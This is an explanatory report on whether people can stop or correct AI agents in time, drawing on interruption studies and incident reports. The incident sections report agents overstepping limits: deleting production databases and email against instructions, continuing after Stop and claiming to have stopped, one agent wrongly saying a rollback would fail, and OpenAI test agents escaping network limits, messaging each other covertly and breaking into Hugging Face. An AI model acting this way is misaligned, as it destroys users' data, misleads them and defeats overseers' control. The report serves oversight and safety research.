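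Willison accepts that asking people to approve every few steps does not make agents safe, and that auto mode is the better option. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would still have run, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. None of the outside tests included human reviewers, so they do not show whether people would have done better than auto mode on ambiguous requests or hidden dangers.

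### Watching a running agent is a different task

Anthropic's testers were shown a command and had as much time as they wanted. Someone supervising a running agent isn't prompted to look, and the agent keeps working while she thinks. However, some problems may be easier to recognise in progress, because a screen full of deleted file names is more alarming than the command that deleted them. The rate at which supervisors with a stop button catch problems could therefore be higher or lower than the testers' 13.6%.

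Older experiments on people who monitor machines come closer to this situation. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the instruments. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had been consistently reliable were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation had varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures well with either kind of automation.

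The flight simulation result probably applies to coding agents in at least one respect. Developers use an agent so that they can do other work, and a good agent is right most of the time. People in the simulation missed failures under the same conditions. But the participants knew how to recognise the signal they were watching for, while a programmer has to work out whether an unfamiliar command is wrong. The programmer can also reread the written record of an agent's session.

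Researchers have measured how long people take to resume control of automated cars. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) prompted 26 drivers in a simulator to take over from the automation, with no emergency on the road, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. An agent that runs a command every four seconds would run about six in 25.7 seconds. A programmer may well be slower than the drivers, who received a prompt and only had to look at a road.

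None of these experiments measured people interrupting a coding agent. Such a test would give each participant a running agent and some work of their own, then have the agent start a harmful series of commands at a random moment. Researchers could count the commands that finished before the participant pressed stop, and how often participants stopped an agent that was doing nothing wrong. *SWE-Touch* (2026) already has a simulated user change the code while an agent works on it, and a real person with a stop key could take that user's place.

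### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Even if a person steps in at the right moment, the model still has to make good use of the correction. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this on models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They recorded how long each model reasoned about a mathematics or programming problem, then repeated the problem and intervened at points between 10% and 90% of that length. There were three kinds of intervention:

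- A hard interrupt closed the reasoning and required an answer at once.
- A soft interrupt asked the model to hurry but let it continue reasoning.
- An update corrected or added to the problem, so that ignoring it led to a wrong answer.

After a hard interrupt, the models generally did better the longer they had already reasoned, so the unfinished reasoning had some value. But on difficult problems they often continued reasoning inside the answer, and in programming tasks some of this reasoning appeared as code comments. The answer could become ten times as long as usual, so a user who wanted it quickly would still have had to wait. Pressing Esc in a coding tool, by contrast, cuts off the text whatever the model is writing.

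Requests to hurry did little harm on easy problems. On hard ones, some models abandoned their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues call this "panic", although the term describes only the pattern in the output. A programmer who tells an agent mid-task to "be quick" may get worse code than one who waits or gives it a smaller task.

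Updates caused the largest losses, up to 60% when they arrived late. In one example, the problem gave a range of scores beginning at 0, and the update changed the start to 1. The model detected the conflict, reread the original problem and treated the correction as doubtful. The researchers then added a sentence, written as if by the model, confirming that the update came from the user. This removed the loss on the easier mathematics problems but only reduced it on the harder mathematics and programming problems. With the sentence in place, adapting to an update usually took fewer tokens than starting again.

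Users of coding tools can't insert words into a model's reasoning, but they can state explicitly that a new instruction replaces an old one. The experiment suggests that this might help but did not test it directly. Most of the models were small ones that anyone can download and run, because the providers of the leading models do not allow this kind of intervention. Each problem was a single question and answer, with no files to change or commands to undo.

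### Correcting an agent partway through a task

An agent that has already acted has to correct the work it has done as well as its answer. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, the tests of website tasks described earlier, the new message usually arrived after 60% of the steps the agent had needed for the original request. Agents did most of their adapting within the next ten actions. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of the tasks after ten more actions and 55% after 30. If a correction has had no effect after about ten actions, waiting longer will probably not help, and the user should interrupt again.

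In one failed task, the user asked for a comparison of walking and driving times and then changed the starting point. The agent could acknowledge the message but still leave the old starting point in the route form, so its final answer described the wrong journey. In some tests, models also did not comply with instructions to shut down. In both cases, the user has to check what the agent does after a message, because an acknowledgement is not enough.

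In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on coding agents, including several of the strongest models of September 2026. They let an agent work partway through a programming task, then saved its files and conversation. From that point they continued the task twice, once with no change and once with a change that mattered to the task, such as a new goal, a colleague's edit or a tool that now worked differently. All 17 systems did worse with the change.

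| System | Success with no change | Success after a change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76% | 16.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.41% | 12.09% |

Part of the gap comes from stricter marking. After a change, an agent also had to recover properly and consult up-to-date information before it finished, and failing any one check failed the whole attempt. Most of the changes were not messages from a user, so the figures do not measure how often steering fails. They still show that a model can be good at programming and cope badly when something changes midway.

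Ordinary tests often missed the failures. In one case, a colleague had added a feature during the task, and the agent removed it while fixing the original fault. All 39 of the project's original tests still passed. In another case, a cancellation arrived after the agent's action had taken effect outside the workspace. The agent compensated for that effect, but its own files still failed the check. A programmer who cancels an action late should therefore inspect both the outside service and the project.

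Old conversation seems to be part of the problem. Huang and colleagues told five of the systems about the change, then let them look up the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. With all three steps, the share of cases in which an agent succeeded both with and without the change rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, but only to between 11% and 18%. Removing the old conversation gave the largest gain in four of the five. Allowing more tokens also helped, but going beyond four times the original budget made almost no difference. After a major change of plan, a user may do better to start a new session with a short description of the current state than to interrupt the old one and continue.

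### Returning to unfinished work

A developer may also interrupt an agent to give it a more urgent task and return to the first one later. Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this switching in *Switch-SWE*. They gave seven coding agents 200 programming tasks in two versions. In one, the agent received all the instructions for the task in order. In the other, it worked on four other unfinished tasks from the same project in between. Each task had its own copy of the files, so work on one could not damage another.

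Switching lowered the agents' task completion rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points, with drops of 6 to 15 points for individual agents, and raised the cost of the work. Since the files were separate and the instructions for the main task were the same, the drop must have come from the shared session. In the records, agents confused the requirements of different tasks and lost track of what they had already done.

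Chang and colleagues then added a module that selects the history relevant to the current task and keeps a short summary of the task's progress. In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, the module raised completion by 5.5 to 15.5 points, depending on the model. A user can get some of the same benefit by opening a separate session for the urgent job. The size of the loss in ordinary use is uncertain, because the researchers chose the 200 tasks partly based on earlier results, and few developers switch among five unfinished tasks in one conversation.

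## Incident reports: stops that failed or came too late

Incident reports describe unplanned failures, sometimes minute by minute, whereas researchers running an experiment choose in advance what will go wrong. The reports help identify which of the four conditions for a useful stop was missing. They can't establish how often stops fail, because people publish disasters and rarely write about sessions where nothing went wrong.

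| Case | Condition that failed | Outcome | Who gives the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, December 2025 to June 2026 | The control halts the work | Agents ran commands, and reportedly committed code, after the user pressed Stop | Users, with replies from Cursor's staff |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | The person can reach the control | An agent went on deleting email while its owner messaged it to stop | The owner |
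| PocketOS, April 2026 | The person notices in time | An agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds | The founder and the hosting company |
| Replit, July 2025 | The person notices in time | An agent deleted a live database | The user and Replit's chief executive |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | The person notices in time | Agents broke into another company's systems over several days | OpenAI, with an outside review of one week |

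### Agents that carried on after Stop

*Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, a thread on Cursor's forum, describes a failed stop in version 2.3.9, dated 28 December 2025. A user had asked the agent to find out why a program was not showing its updated fields. The agent kept troubleshooting after the user typed several requests to stop, and it kept restarting things in the terminal after the user pressed the stop and cancel buttons. A Cursor staff member replied that the agent had written "Stopped. Waiting for your next instruction." and had immediately begun a new task, a search for Python cache files. The staff member called this "definitely a critical bug".

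The word "Stopped" probably came from the model and not from the program around it, so it didn't show that anything had stopped. Some models in Munirathinam's trials likewise acknowledged a notice to halt and then issued more commands. The buttons' failure is more serious, because a button is supposed to act on the program whatever the model writes. Nobody in the thread explains why they failed. One possible cause is the message queue, since Cursor's editor holds new messages by default. If the user's earlier requests to stop were still queued, ending one turn would have started another, giving the model another chance to find something to do.

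The staff member suggested closing the terminal by hand, restarting Cursor if the agent stopped responding, and, as a last resort, closing the chat and starting a new one. The first two are forced stops, which can leave files half written.

The user installed version 2.3.10 and did not see the fault again, but a later post in the thread reports it in version 2.3.18. *Cursor won't stop sometimes* describes a similar fault in that version, where the agent paused after the user pressed Stop and then resumed editing. This happened many times a day. Cursor's staff called it a known issue and said a fix was in progress. Neither thread confirms that the fix was released.

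In June 2026, a user of Cursor 3.7.19 reported in *Cursor Agent is acting uncontrollably after prompts are stopped* that the agent changed and deleted files, and sometimes committed code, after the user pressed Stop. When the user deleted a file by hand, the agent recreated it. The agent recreated it again after a second deletion, and once more after the user archived the conversation.

Cursor's staff explained that Stop ends the turn but does not necessarily interrupt a command that has already started. With auto-approve on, an action already in progress can therefore take effect after the user clicks Stop. This could explain a late edit or commit, but it less convincingly explains a file that came back three times, unless a long-running command was writing it.

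Cursor's servers had recorded the two requests the user reported as "completed normally", and the staff asked for a screen recording because their logs did not capture what happened on the user's machine. The user objected that this was a safety problem too. If a stop fails and the provider's records look normal, neither side can tell which commands ran after the user clicked stop. A local log of when each command started and ended would show this.

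Cursor's staff advised the user to require approval for every terminal command, keep file-deletion protection on, and restore files from checkpoints or Git. These measures work before a command starts or after it has done its damage, so none of them makes Stop more dependable. Requiring approval for every command also brings back the routine prompts that Anthropic's testers mostly clicked through.

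Forum threads are weak evidence of how common a fault is. The user who complained in June was also seeking a refund for the rest of an annual subscription, which gave them a reason to describe the problem in strong terms. But Cursor's staff confirmed the bug in one thread, called it a known issue in another and confirmed the gap in what Stop covers in the third, so these reports are more credible than an unanswered complaint. ConnectOnion and Joshi also both found commands in their own software that kept running after a stop.

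### Shouting at an agent from a phone

OpenClaw is a general assistant rather than a coding tool, and is advertised on its website as clearing an inbox, sending emails and managing a calendar (Fortune, 2026). But like a coding agent, it works by running commands on its owner's computer, and its best-known failure began with an instruction that programmers also give.

Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's Superintelligence group, had used OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks before giving it access to her real one. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent began deleting email anyway. According to her explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the resulting summary of the conversation left out her instruction.

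Yue noticed within minutes and was holding a phone connected to the agent, so she seemed to have what she needed to stop it. Her screenshots show these messages:

- At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on.
- At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that".
- At 6:02 she wrote "Stop don't do anything".
- At 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW".

The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a comment about looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. She later wrote to the agent that she could not stop it until she "killed all the processes on the host", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

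She had a working stop control on her phone but did not know how to use it. A reply on X, quoted in PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini*, pointed out that sending only the word "stop" would have aborted the task, though she might have had to repeat it if several tasks were waiting. OpenClaw checked whether an entire message matched one of its stop phrases. "Stop don't do anything" apparently did not match, so the program passed it to the model as an ordinary message.

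Within days of Yue's post on 23 February, OpenClaw published the notes for version 2026.2.24, which added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as stop phrases. The program also began accepting stop phrases that end in punctuation, and the notes give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as the example. The notes do not mention Yue, but their wording strongly suggests that her post prompted the change. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, "stop don't do anything" now works too, so any of her last three messages would trigger an abort today.

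Even after the repair, a phrase that is not on the list, such as "leave my email alone", goes to the model by default, and the model reads it only when it is next due to respond. OpenClaw offers a setting under which any new message aborts the current run. That would work better in an emergency, but the user would lose the run whenever she added a detail. The same page tells the user to ask the agent to end a command running in the background, so stopping it also depends on the model. With a "Stop" button on the phone that bypasses the model, she would not have to remember a phrase in a panic.

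Yue called her overconfidence a "rookie mistake". It is easy to make, because a successful trial on a small inbox could not reveal a fault that appears only when the conversation is long enough to need a summary. A programmer who tries an agent on a small project and then moves it to a large one takes the same risk. A permission rule that blocked deletion would still have applied after the compaction, because the software would have enforced it regardless of what the summary left out.

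The details come almost entirely from Yue. PC Gamer wondered whether the story was real, because trying "stop" by itself seemed so obvious. *Incident 1542* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database's public collection of reported AI harms, is based on one news article and states only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails. It is unclear from Yue's account how many messages she lost. The agent mentioned moving email to the trash in one of its comments, and Gmail normally keeps trashed email for 30 days, so she may have been able to restore it. The change to OpenClaw's stop phrases does support the central point that the program had not recognised at least two of her messages as commands to stop.

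### A database gone in nine seconds

PocketOS is a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026 while working on a task in the staging environment, a test copy of the service. The agent used an access token for Railway, the company that hosted the data. Jeremy Crane, PocketOS's founder, said his company had created the token for routine work on domain names and did not know it could also delete stored data.

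A single request deleted both the database and its backups, because Railway kept them in the same storage volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

The stop button had almost no chance of helping, because Railway carried out deletion requests as soon as they arrived. By the earlier calculation of delay, a user already looking at the screen needed six seconds to understand the problem and halt the agent, so they might have pressed the key within nine seconds. But cancelling the command after Railway received the request would not have brought the data back. Crane complained that Railway's interface had not asked for confirmation or warned that the volume held production data. An approval prompt in Cursor could have helped only if the person reading it understood that a request about a test environment would delete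 the live database.

Crane says he contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The newest backup that PocketOS could recover on its own was three months old, but Railway later restored the data. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad cites a 29 April post in which Railway says it used separate "disaster backups", which it keeps at another site whether or not the customer has set up backups.

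PocketOS could not have counted on this. Another Railway customer had lost a volume through the same kind of request eleven days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told that customer that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through Railway's website, not to those requested by a program.

Railway has since made every volume deletion reversible for 48 hours, according to its post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. This extends the time for noticing such a deletion from nine seconds to two days, which no improvement to a stop button could do. But the change covers only the deletion of whole volumes. The customer docrocket-mad had lost data through a command that removes tables from inside a database, and was asking Railway to search its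 disaster backups for a copy.

The details of what the agent did come from Crane, who had an obvious interest in blaming his suppliers. Railway confirmed the parts that matter most here in its post, acknowledging that its interface deleted volumes immediately, with no way to undo the deletion.

### Replit's deletion nine months earlier

Replit's agent had caused a similar loss in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with the agent and posting about the work on X. He had declared a freeze that barred the agent from changing anything without his permission, but it deleted the live database anyway. By Lemkin's account, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

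As in the PocketOS case, Lemkin learned of the deletion after it had happened, so he had nothing left to interrupt. But he could recover the data himself. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, yet Replit's rollback function worked when he tried it. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that was still there. After an incident, asking the hosting company or checking the backup system is safer than asking the agent that caused it.

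Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Like Railway, Replit responded by limiting what an agent could destroy. Neither company presented a faster stop as the remedy, and it would have made no difference in either case.

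### Weeks of warnings at OpenAI

There was time to intervene when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents weren't helping a programmer at the time; OpenAI was internally testing their ability to find and exploit security weaknesses, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet. A technical report by OpenAI gives the dates.

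| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI observed instances of both |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | An alert sounded; on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | Staff found that agents had taken control of it, shut it down and revoked credentials |
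| 7 July | Began work again | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked |
| 19 July | Gained further control of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected the two incidents and stopped the tests |

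OpenAI stopped the tests 12 days after the agents got back onto the internet on 8 July. Its staff acted within about a day of understanding the 19 July alert. An earlier decision to stop could have saved weeks, compared with hours at most from a quicker stop mechanism.

The people on call had received an alert and traced the activity to a particular test. They could have ended it, but on 27 June they judged that they did not need to. This is the difficulty Passi and Singh raise about pause buttons, that a person must know when to press them. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the agents' message board or its significance. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

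OpenAI stopped the agents on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, after blocking the weaknesses it knew about. By 8 July the agents had found another weakness and were back on the internet. The stop had worked, but OpenAI then wrongly judged it safe to restart, without yet understanding how the agents were cooperating.

Hugging Face noticed the attack sooner than OpenAI. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether it had been affected as a customer. The companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI asked for help revoking some credentials its agents had collected and learned that Hugging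 Face had already revoked them during its own investigation. Only OpenAI could switch the agents off, so Hugging Face was limited to blocking their access to its systems.

### Stopping the models themselves

When the tests ended on 20 July, OpenAI's staff also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. The day before, agents running a different model had regained administrator access with material left over from the earlier activity. An emergency stop for a group of agents therefore has to cover whatever they have built or altered, because later agents may use it to continue the same activity.

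OpenAI then widened the stop in stages. By 23 July, it had reports that all work involving the model family was shut down. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the internal research model that had driven most of the attack, along with models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version that was still running. Finding every copy took nine days from the first containment measures, even though the copies were on OpenAI's own machines and its whole security team was looking.

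Longer pauses followed. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead links the pause to incidents over the summer, and reports that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional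 safeguards.

Unlike a programmer pressing Esc, a company decides on a pause of this kind over hours or days, usually after the harmful activity has ended, to prevent the next incident. A programmer who stops an agent by mistake loses a few minutes, but a company that halts its largest training run falls behind its competitors. That gives the people in charge a reason to wait for stronger evidence. The condition on the September pause at least addresses the mistake of early July by tying the restart to safeguards rather than a date.

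OpenAI wrote the main account of its own failure, and the security company CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, published a separate 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore covers what the agents did during the attack, but not the decision of 27 June or anything OpenAI did after the alert of 19 July. The account of how people responded depends mostly on OpenAI.

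### Why successful interrupts go unreported

Yue's forced stop came closest to success among these cases. The agent's comment indicated that it would continue until it had cleared all the old email, so killing its processes presumably saved the rest, but the stop came several minutes late. The only public examples of prompt interrupts are minor. In the README request in the SWE-chat collection, for instance, the user stopped an agent that had begun to install software, avoiding an unwanted installation that might have done no harm.

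Serious cases must exist. About 70 of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed had intervened because an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Some of them may have simply refused the command at an approval prompt, and some of the commands may have been harmless, but it would be surprising if none of the 70 had prevented any damage.

People have little reason to report that they stopped an agent in time. A programmer who stops one before it deletes a folder still has the folder, and she may not know what she prevented, because the command might have failed or the agent might have corrected itself. Journalists have no outage to report and no company to ask for a statement. Public collections depend on what others publish, and they can be slow to add even a widely shared failure. The AI Incident Database created its entry on Yue's inbox in June, almost four months after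 the event.

Incident reports are a poor guide to how well stop controls work, because failed stops are more likely to be reported than successful ones. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 dangerous commands and users stop 900 of them in time. If one failure in ten becomes public but only one success in a thousand, readers will hear of ten failures and about one success. They would conclude that the stop button almost never works, even though it worked nine times out of ten. Failures can also go unreported, since a user may never discover that a file was deleted.

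Aviation partly addresses this problem with a confidential system, run by NASA since 1976, through which pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses so investigators can learn from them. Makers of coding tools could begin with records they already have. Claude Code's log marks each interrupt next to the tool call that the user cut short. With users' permission, experts could review a sample of these calls and judge which would have caused damage without the interrupt.
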